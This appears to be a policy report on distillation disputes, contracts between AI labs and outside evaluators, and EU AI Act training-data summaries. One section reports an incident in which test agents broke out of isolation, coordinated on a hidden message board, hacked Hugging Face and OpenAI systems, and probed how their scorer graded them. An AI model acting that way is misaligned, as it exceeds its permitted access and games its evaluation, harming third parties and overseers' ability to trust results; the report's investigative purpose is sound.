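The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs, but that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' measure the role of distillation across China's AI sector.

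Some researchers have publicly described their own use of distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to further train an Alibaba model. Such papers confirm that distillation happens, but not the scale that the agencies allege or the use of disguised accounts.

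Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the agencies' detail on each company unusually specific. The agencies list the American models involved, approximate dates and the skills each company wanted, but outsiders cannot check these conclusions against account records or samples of the traffic.

Parts of the list are also questionable. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a group of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but these include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or some of the names must be wrong. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has publicly released, so Moonshot would not have needed a disguised account to use it. These problems do not disprove the main accusation, but resolving them would require the underlying records.

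The lineage tests are little help here because a distilled model does not inherit its teacher's weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, distillation raised a student's agreement with its teacher by 1.4 percentage points, but the ancestry score was only about 0.002. Stemma's results include distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues tested whether each one matched its starting base model, not the teacher that generated its training data.

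The best evidence is private. American developers can check which accounts sent suspicious requests, and the Chinese companies know what they trained on. The American developers may have good reasons to withhold their logs, including protecting customers' privacy and not teaching distillers how to avoid detection. Nothing public shows that a confidentiality contract prevents either side from releasing its records.

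The accusation also affects Composer 2. The agencies do not name Kimi K2.5, but if they are right about Kimi K2 and Moonshot developed K2.5 from it, then Composer 2's lineage includes GPT-4o. Cursor could not confirm this even by disclosing all its contracts and training records, because the relevant records would be at Moonshot and OpenAI.

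## Contracts between AI labs and outside evaluators

Developers voluntarily let some outsiders see their private records. An outside evaluator is a person or firm independent of the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI labs promised embedded evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, warned that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked the access or resources they needed.

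### What an evaluator's contract decides

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs usually negotiate these contracts one at a time and that the public rarely sees the terms. The table shows how the main terms could affect an evaluator trying to check the training records of Heron, the invented model.

| Term | What it decides | Possible effect on a check of Heron |
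|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the evaluator may investigate | A contract to test Heron for bias might not cover the newspaper license |
| Access | Which models, records and employees the evaluator can consult | Larkfield might provide only a selection of its training files |
| Supervision | Whether employees watch the evaluator work | An engineer might not discuss the base model in front of a colleague |
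| Retention | What the evaluator may keep afterward | Nobody could recheck a finding if the supporting files stayed at Larkfield |
| Redaction | Which details the lab may remove from the report | Larkfield could delete the base model's name |
| Approval | Whether the evaluator needs consent to publish | Larkfield could block the complete report |
| Work for rivals | Which other labs the evaluator may work for, and when | The evaluator might be unable to inspect the partner whose model wrote Heron's questions |

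A lab's right to redact an evaluator's report is weaker than a right to approve it, because the evaluator can still publish something. The difference is smaller if the lab may redact anything that is not already public, since most of what an evaluator learns inside a company is not public.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the attack and the terms under which they investigated it. About 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated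 from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the automated scorer graded their tasks.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking tasks had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resemble ones METR had proposed in an earlier post. In that post, METR had also asked how such behavior arises during training, the question for which training records would have been most useful. The agreement left out this question, OpenAI's safeguards, and the full extent of the security breach.

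OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that both were out of scope.

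The researchers were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to six days and about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

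An evaluator could check a training dataset in a similar way, but would need a second record to compare it with, like the message board in this case. Larkfield's acquisition logs might work if the evaluator had reason to trust them. A list that Larkfield compiled for the audit would be less useful because it could omit the same files as the dataset.

To read all the transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits for this work, but METR took no payment from OpenAI.

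An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. If so, a security decision kept the model from the investigators, and a contract granting them more access might not have helped.

### What OpenAI removed from the report

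The agreement let METR give a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some quantitative details and part of one agent's name, citing intellectual property.

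One redaction bears directly on provenance. METR notes in brackets that OpenAI removed "some context about how this model was trained and used", again for intellectual property reasons. The missing text might name a dataset or an earlier model, or it might only describe a training technique. METR attributes the redaction to OpenAI's own interests and does not mention a supplier.

The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This helps readers judge a redacted report without revealing the confidential information. But it covers only the conclusions the evaluators were allowed to reach. For example, a report on agents' behavior could omit the name of a base model without affecting its conclusions.

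Apart from any contractual limits, METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it feared that a discouraging experience would make them less willing to invite investigators in future. METR says this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could have chosen not to invite anyone. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

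### The dispute over who controls publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, in private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors.

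*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both labs wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one of Reuters' sources.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. Anthropic reserves the right to review and approve reports from firms new to its models during an initial learning period. OpenAI denied seeking approval over complete reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

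Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, and a lab has good reason to correct the firm's errors before publication. But Anthropic could do that with a right to comment. A right to approve reports also lets it block accurate ones, and a new firm that hopes to become a trusted one has a reason not to object.

OpenAI's approach lets evaluators reach their own conclusions but can still affect the evidence behind those conclusions. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

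Reuters also saw a contract that some labs already use. According to Stan, it allows evaluation firms to publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, the contract gives evaluators more freedom than either lab described and conflicts with OpenAI's practice of removing such details. Stan's wording may be missing a "not", or a condition limiting the permission to certain findings. The claim is too doubtful to use as evidence that evaluators can publish a lab's training records.

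On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control. The signatories also wanted evaluators to be open about their access and the broader terms of each evaluation. A lab that fears leaks would find this second demand easier to accept, since evaluators can describe their access without revealing what they saw.

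### OpenAI's first embedded evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, rules for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The table combines the evaluators' announcements with OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

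| Evaluator | Assignment | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
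| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | OpenAI's internal evaluations |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The model's internal activity |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience.

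OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. But the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the four organizations credible and their investigations valuable.

Apollo has published unusually specific terms for its reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

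Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule keeps casual or mistaken remarks from being published as facts about the company, but it also makes interviews less useful for tracing a model's lineage. Suppose a Larkfield engineer told an evaluator which company had supplied Heron's base model. If the license forbade Larkfield to reveal the name, Larkfield could not attest to it for publication. The evaluator might report only that Larkfield had declined to confirm something about the model's origins.

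### How far these contracts reach into training data and lineage

OpenAI lists training and evaluation data among the resources that evaluators in its pilot may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is much more than a researcher with public access gets, and the auditing experiments suggest that this access could help Apollo decide what to test for.

The purpose of each assessment determines which data is relevant. Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded a model for working against its developers. The examples and grading rules used in reinforcement learning could help answer that, but a newspaper license would not. OpenAI probably created many of those examples and rules itself. METR's first assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, so it may not involve any of the web pages, books and licensed archives that models usually learn from at an earlier stage.

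Lineage could come up more directly if OpenAI had used an internal model to write training text. An evaluator looking for the source of an unwanted trait would then have reason to ask about that model, but could examine it only if OpenAI had selected it. The redactions would determine whether the public learned the model's name.

Older forms of outside testing deal less with provenance. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside groups early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups tested abilities including long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. An evaluator can run most such tests without knowing where the training data came from.

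### When a supplier's consent is also necessary

An embedded evaluator, like any auditor admitted by contract, may need a supplier's consent as well as the lab's, even with an employee's login. A stricter NDA between Larkfield and the evaluator would not remove any need for the newspaper's consent, because the newspaper's rights come from a different contract.

Some licenses may allow an evaluator access. Ezel's template, for example, allows access by named contractors, and a firm that the lab pays might qualify as a contractor more easily than one that refuses payment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September to pay Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A supplier could still object that contractors may use its archive only to help build the model, which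 is not an evaluator's job.

There is little public evidence that a supplier's contract has blocked an evaluation. METR's explanations for its redactions refer to OpenAI's intellectual property. The closest they come to citing another company's interest is a footnote about the search terms OpenAI used to select transcripts. METR omitted some of these terms because they mentioned third-party services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. This protected other companies from publicity, but METR does not say that a contract required it.

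The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the evaluators described so far had little reason to test the barrier. The three Hugging Face investigators had no mandate to ask about training data, and evaluators who only query a model do not need a supplier's documents. System cards, the reports that labs publish alongside new models, are also a poor place to look for evidence of the barrier because they mostly report test results. If a lab left a licensed dataset out of the material it offered, the evaluator might not know the dataset existed.

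Apollo's assessment could provide better evidence because Apollo has the right to publish a list of questions it could not assess, which would let it report that some training data was unavailable. Readers would learn the most if Apollo could also say whether this was because of OpenAI, a supplier or a missing record.

### The risk of leaks to competitors

The labs' fear of leaks is reasonable, and a breach may be impossible to repair. A lab can sue an evaluator who reveals a secret, but competitors who learned the secret would still know it. An evaluator could also leak valuable information without copying any files. Telling a second lab that a training method had failed at the first could save it months of experiments, and the second lab's model would show no evidence of the leak.

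Evaluators also pose a particular risk because they need the same skills as the labs' own researchers and can easily take jobs at competing labs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum has gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. Bak-Coleman's main concern is that evaluators may go easy on labs that could employ them. The same gaps would worry a lab with secrets to protect, although the forum's September letter says that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators.

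A lab also has obligations to other companies. Under terms like those in Ezel's template, a supplier could hold the lab responsible if an evaluator leaked part of a licensed dataset. The amounts at stake are large too. Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and a training method that competitors lack could account for some of that value.

These risks justify requiring evaluators to work on the lab's premises, limiting what they can copy and imposing cooling-off periods. The labs also discussed having employees observe evaluators, which has greater drawbacks. Observation could prevent theft, but it would also show the lab which problems the evaluators were investigating and might discourage staff from speaking openly. A lab could reduce these drawbacks by recording file access and checking what leaves the secure environment.

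Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would protect both labs' secrets but make model lineage harder to trace across companies. If one lab had trained a model on another's outputs, an evaluator at the first lab could find the synthetic text, but the second lab would have the records of how the model that generated it was trained. A different team could investigate each lab, but the teams' contracts would have to let them compare results.

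Confidentiality is also a harder problem for provenance audits than for safety tests. An evaluator can report that a model deceives its users without revealing how the developer trained it, but reporting that Heron descends from a particular company's model discloses the secret. A right to publish key findings would therefore conflict with a base model license that forbids disclosure, even if the evaluator omitted every technical detail. The evaluator could publish a narrower conclusion, such as that Larkfield had shown a license for every dataset examined. This would reassure some readers but would not help a safety researcher who needed to know which base model to test.

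### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, before most of these disputes, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They recommend access, in proportion to the audit's scope, to a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They accept that much of this should stay secret but argue that labs can share it safely, as companies already do with financial auditors, potential buyers and firms hired to test their security.

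They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the premises and under a restrictive NDA. An AI system could also analyze or summarize records too sensitive to share directly. For Heron, such a system might search the newspaper archive for questions from a safety test and report only the number of matches. The newspaper might accept this more readily than human access, although even the result could be confidential under a broad license.

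Another proposal is to write different versions of the audit report for different readers. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the developer's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. A regulator with the full text could see whether the redactions had hidden a serious problem. The developer would still have to check whether its supplier contracts allowed it to share the full text, especially if it gave the report to the regulator voluntarily.

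Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out materially significant deception. For training data, a low level could mean accepting Larkfield's list of datasets, while the highest would require enough independent checking to rule out an important hidden dataset. The researchers place the best current practice at the first level and say the top two are not yet feasible. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. It involves more confidential information than the first and less reliance on the company's own statements.

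Their recommendations also include standard contract terms, so that a lab cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms in either direction. They call for safe harbors too, which would protect good-faith auditors from liability if they followed best practices. A safe harbor that covered only the auditor would not solve the supplier problem, because the newspaper could still sue Larkfield for opening its archive.

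Developers could deal with this problem when they negotiate new licenses. Confidentiality clauses often let a company show a contract to its lawyers, accountants or potential buyers, and the parties could add outside evaluators to that list. Older licenses would need amendments, and a supplier might ask for something in return.

### Audits under new laws and voluntary commitments

Illinois has passed SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) lists OpenAI's support for a bill called the FRONTIER Act among the signs that AI companies are looking for outside accountability.

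A legal duty to have an audit does not necessarily override a supplier's confidentiality clause. If a statute requires a developer to give its auditor particular records, the clause's exception for disclosures required by law would normally apply to them. If the statute only requires the developer to hire an auditor, a supplier could argue that the developer can comply without disclosing the supplier's confidential records. The audit's scope also matters, because an auditor checking whether a developer followed its published safety policy would need training records only if the policy contained commitments about them.

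The labs may also create their own rules. Rubio-Licht describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. Members could agree to open their records to it, but that agreement would not bind data suppliers that had not joined.

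The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments, so it would not trigger the compelled-disclosure exception either, and a lab would still need its suppliers' permission to show an auditor restricted material. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may sign the first contracts without knowing what those standards will require. OpenAI presents its embedded pilot as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

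## The EU AI Act: a public summary and a confidential file

Unlike the White House Accord, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates legal duties that can trigger the compelled-disclosure exception. The duties about training records apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. These are companies that develop models able to perform a wide range of tasks and offer them on the EU market, wherever the companies are based.

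Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Article 53(1)(a) also requires them to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Providers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must publish the summary.

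Both duties began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market then have until August 2, 2027 to publish their summaries. If they cannot find some of the information despite their best efforts, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they may explain the gap instead. A developer that kept poor records of an old model can therefore comply without reconstructing them.

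### What a provider must publish

Providers must use a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from the first large run to fine-tuning, but the level of detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

A provider must name and link to its large public datasets. A dataset is large if, after filtering, it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would name only datasets above 300 billion tokens and describe the others in general terms. A file of safety test questions might contain a few million tokens, so the summary would not reveal that a model had trained on it.

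For websites that the provider crawled itself, the template requires the crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of content, and how the crawler handled paywalls and sites' instructions not to crawl them. The provider must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The owner of an unlisted site can ask whether the provider used it, but the provider does not have to answer. Web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive, count as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on the archive does not have to list any sites.

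A provider must state whether it trained on people's interactions with its models or on user data from its other services, and must describe those services. It does not have to say how much of this data it used. For a final category, which covers sources such as scanned documents and examples written by paid labelers, the provider only has to give a description in its own words.

The template also has boxes for the total amount of each type of data. The middle box for text covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a range far too wide for the kind of arithmetic that confirmed IBM's figures for Granite. The top box is no more informative, since Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that it includes both SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

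### Why licensed data requires so little detail

A provider that has licensed content from copyright owners or their representatives must state that it has such licenses and tick the types of content they cover. It does not have to name a licensor, describe the content or say how many licenses it has. The Commission says this protects trade secrets and that the rightsholders concerned are already parties to the agreements.

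This reason holds for the newspaper group that supplied Larkfield, which would learn nothing from a public notice about its own license. It is weaker for the freelance journalists whose articles are in the archive. The Commission also puts licenses from collecting societies and content aggregators in this category, and the writers they represent may not know which developers have bought access.

A safety auditor is not a party to the license. An auditor who knew the newspaper's name could ask it whether the archive contained questions from a safety test, or check whether other models with the same fault had trained on the same archive. With only a ticked box, the auditor would not know whom to ask. The name would still be much less useful than the archive itself, which the auditors in the earlier experiments would have wanted to search.

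The Commission lists five purposes for the summary. The first is to help people enforce copyright and other intellectual property rights, and the argument about rightsholders fits only that one. The others are to support data protection, help companies assess the diversity of a model's data, enable scientific research, and make markets more transparent. A researcher studying harms associated with a model's data has the same problem as the safety auditor.

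At least one company, IBM, voluntarily named all four of its licensors, although the Commission could reply that such a list would show competitors which archives a developer considered worth buying. A confidentiality clause would probably not have stopped the Commission from requiring names, but it can stop a developer from adding them voluntarily in the template's optional comments.

Confidentiality contracts more directly affect private datasets that a provider obtained in other ways, for example from a data broker that does not represent the copyright owners. The provider must name the main ones only if they are publicly known. Otherwise, it gives a general description of their content. A contract that prevents a dataset from becoming publicly known therefore allows the provider to leave its name out of the summary. This is why OpenAI could cover GPT-5.2's private datasets in one general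 sentence.

### How the template treats model lineage

The template is stricter about lineage. A provider that modifies a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name that model and link to its summary if one exists. The provider reports only the data it added. A reader can follow the links from one summary to the next, as long as every developer in the chain has published one.

Two early summaries differ in what they disclose about model lineage. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found that the Polish project SpeakLeash identified its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model that SmolLM3 was built from. Blankvoort and colleagues assumed that this earlier model predated the publishing requirement and did not mark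 the summary down.

Many modified models need no summary. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose Heron's base model had been trained on 12 trillion tokens, like IBM's Granite 3.0 8B. Larkfield would reach a third of the original computing power after training on about 4 trillion more tokens. A newspaper archive of ten million articles, at 1,000 tokens each, would supply only 0.25% of those 4 trillion. If Larkfield had added little else, it could sell Heron in the EU without publicly naming the base model.

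Composer 2 appears to be well above the threshold. Lee Robinson estimated that Cursor used about three times as much computing power on it as training Kimi K2.5 originally took. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offered it in the EU, the company should have published a summary naming Kimi by launch day, even if its contracts required confidentiality. The AI Office could not enforce this in March 2026 because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

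If a provider used distillation, the template requires it to name any general-purpose model on the market that generated synthetic data for it. For other models that did so, including the provider's own internal ones, the provider must give "information", but the template does not expressly require a name. The information must include a general description of the model's training data if the provider knows this and if copyright owners or others need it to exercise their rights.

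What a developer must disclose about synthetic data also depends on how it obtained the data. If a vendor generates the data on the developer's behalf, the rule about naming the model applies. If the developer downloads a public dataset that someone else generated with GPT-4o, it reports the dataset as public data and might never mention GPT-4o. A ready-made synthetic dataset from a private seller seems to count as a private dataset, which needs only a general description. The rule also excludes using AI to clean or enrich data, for example by writing image descriptions. A hidden trait might pass through those descriptions as it did through number sequences, but the summary would not identify the model that wrote them.

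### A completed summary for Heron

Larkfield's completed template might look like the one below, assuming that Larkfield is a small company, that it crawled enough web pages to become Heron's provider, and that both the base model and the partner's model were already on the EU market.

| Part of the template | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|
| Model that Larkfield modified | The base model's name and a link to its summary |
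| Amount of text | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | None |
| Data licensed by rightsholders | Yes, text |
| Other private datasets | Yes, text: English transcripts of companies' earnings calls |
| Crawled websites | The crawler's name, behavior and dates, and 1,000 domains out of the five million it visited |
| User data | None |
| Synthetic data | Yes, text: the partner model's name and a link to its summary |
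| Other sources | None |

The summary leaves out the names of the newspaper and the transcript vendor but identifies both models in Heron's lineage. Larkfield would have to name those models even if the model license and the joint development agreement were confidential. A safety auditor could then read the partner's summary to see whether the partner's model shared a base with Heron, which is the main warning sign for hidden traits.

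The answers would change if the base model's developer had sold the model to Larkfield outside the EU and never offered it in the EU. The rule about naming a modified model and the rule that lets Larkfield report just its own data both apply only to models already on the EU market. Larkfield might then also have to summarize the base model's training data, which it may never have seen.

### What the AI Office can request

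The technical documentation covers more than the public summary. Annex XI of the Act requires a provider to record the type, provenance and number of its data points, and how it obtained, selected and filtered them. The documentation must also describe the training process and the computing power used. Annex XI does not expressly require copies of licenses, acquisition logs or the datasets.

Many providers organize this material in the Model Documentation Form, which is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The form marks who may receive each item: the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. All three can learn the broad types of data and the name of any marketed model that the provider modified. Only the authorities receive the description of how the provider obtained and selected its data. For third-party data, this includes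 how the provider obtained the rights, unless the public summary already explains that. The description need only be a few hundred words, so a developer with 40 licenses could write it without naming every licensor. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI declined to sign the code's transparency chapter. The company must still keep the documentation the Act requires.

If the file doesn't contain enough detail, Article 91 lets the Commission request additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. For example, the AI Office might ask for Larkfield's newspaper license to check that the archive came from a rightsholder and belonged in the part of the template that requires the least detail.

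Article 91 applies only to providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office could question Larkfield, and the developers of the base model and the partner's model if they offer those models in the EU. It could not use Article 91 to obtain records from the newspaper or the transcript vendor. If the vendor never told Larkfield where its recordings came from, Larkfield could not tell the AI Office.

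The link to compliance also limits what the AI Office can ask about safety. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, so the AI Office could reasonably ask such a provider about harmful training data. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. If Heron's training took about 10²⁴, the AI Office would find it harder to justify asking about a hidden bias toward one company's shares.

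Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when it has received insufficient information or wants to investigate systemic risks. The Office can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The article does not mention access to training datasets, and testing a model cannot show how its developer obtained the data.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. This is the closest the Act comes to allowing an outside audit without the developer's consent, but the experts work for the Commission and cannot publish freely. The Act gives independent researchers no right to request the file, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets some researchers seek data from large online platforms.

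Article 78 imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. It protects the trade secrets of any person or company, so it covers the newspaper's secrets in Larkfield's file as well as Larkfield's own. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These limits reassure suppliers, but a later investigator may not find a license in the AI Office's archive.

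The AI Office can check whether a summary is complete and order corrections, but the Commission explains that the office will not make a "work-by-work assessment" or check for specific content. The Commission refers disputes over whether a developer used a particular book or article to mediation and the courts.

| Question about Heron | What the public sees | What the AI Office can request | What neither is certain to get |
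|---|---|---|---|
| Who licensed the news archive? | That Larkfield has at least one license for text | The newspaper's name, and the license if it is necessary to assess compliance | The newspaper's contracts with its writers |
| Where did the transcripts come from? | A general description | How Larkfield obtained them and the rights to use them | The vendor's own sources |
| Which websites did Larkfield crawl? | The top 1,000 domains | The complete list, if necessary to check the summary | Records that Larkfield never kept |
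| What was the base model? | Its name, if it was on the EU market | Its developer's documentation, if the Act requires that developer to keep it | Documentation from a developer that never offered the model in the EU |
| Could the partner's model have passed on a hidden trait? | The partner model's name, if it was on the EU market | Information relevant to the Act's obligations | The partner's training data |
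| Did Heron train on a particular article or test question? | No answer | Possibly the records, though the AI Office does not check individual works | A definite answer, if Larkfield recorded only the names of large collections |

### Supplier contracts for high-risk systems

The Act also covers contracts between companies. Suppose a recruitment firm used Heron in a tool that ranked job applicants. The Act classifies such tools as high-risk, so the firm would have to meet detailed requirements, including some on the origin of training data. Article 25(4) requires the firm and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply.

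This means the contract must provide for some disclosure. Larkfield could not sell Heron to the firm for this purpose under an agreement that forbade all questions about how Heron works. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

However, the information goes to the recruitment firm, which may have to keep it confidential. The Act does not specify a standard set of records, so the two companies have to agree on what is necessary. Under its introductory recitals, suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. It is also unclear whether a company two steps away, such as the newspaper group, counts as a supplier to the firm. If not, Larkfield's promises to the newspaper group could still limit what Larkfield can tell the firm.

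Regulators have stronger rights over high-risk systems than over general-purpose models. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access, where their tasks require it, to the training, validation and testing datasets that the provider used to develop a high-risk system. Articles 91 and 92 don't refer to datasets so explicitly. But the recruitment firm can give access only to the data it holds, and Larkfield holds Heron's training data.

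None of this applies yet. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. None of the changes Yicai reports affect the public summary.

### The summaries developers have published

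Large developers were slow to comply. Google and OpenAI at first put only very brief descriptions of training data in the documents accompanying their models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, all from smaller organizations, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary in March, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

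The number of summaries then grew quickly. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 in early August. Its latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80, and another 46 models appear to lack a summary. Some of the growth comes from new models and better searching, but developers probably also published more because enforcement was approaching.

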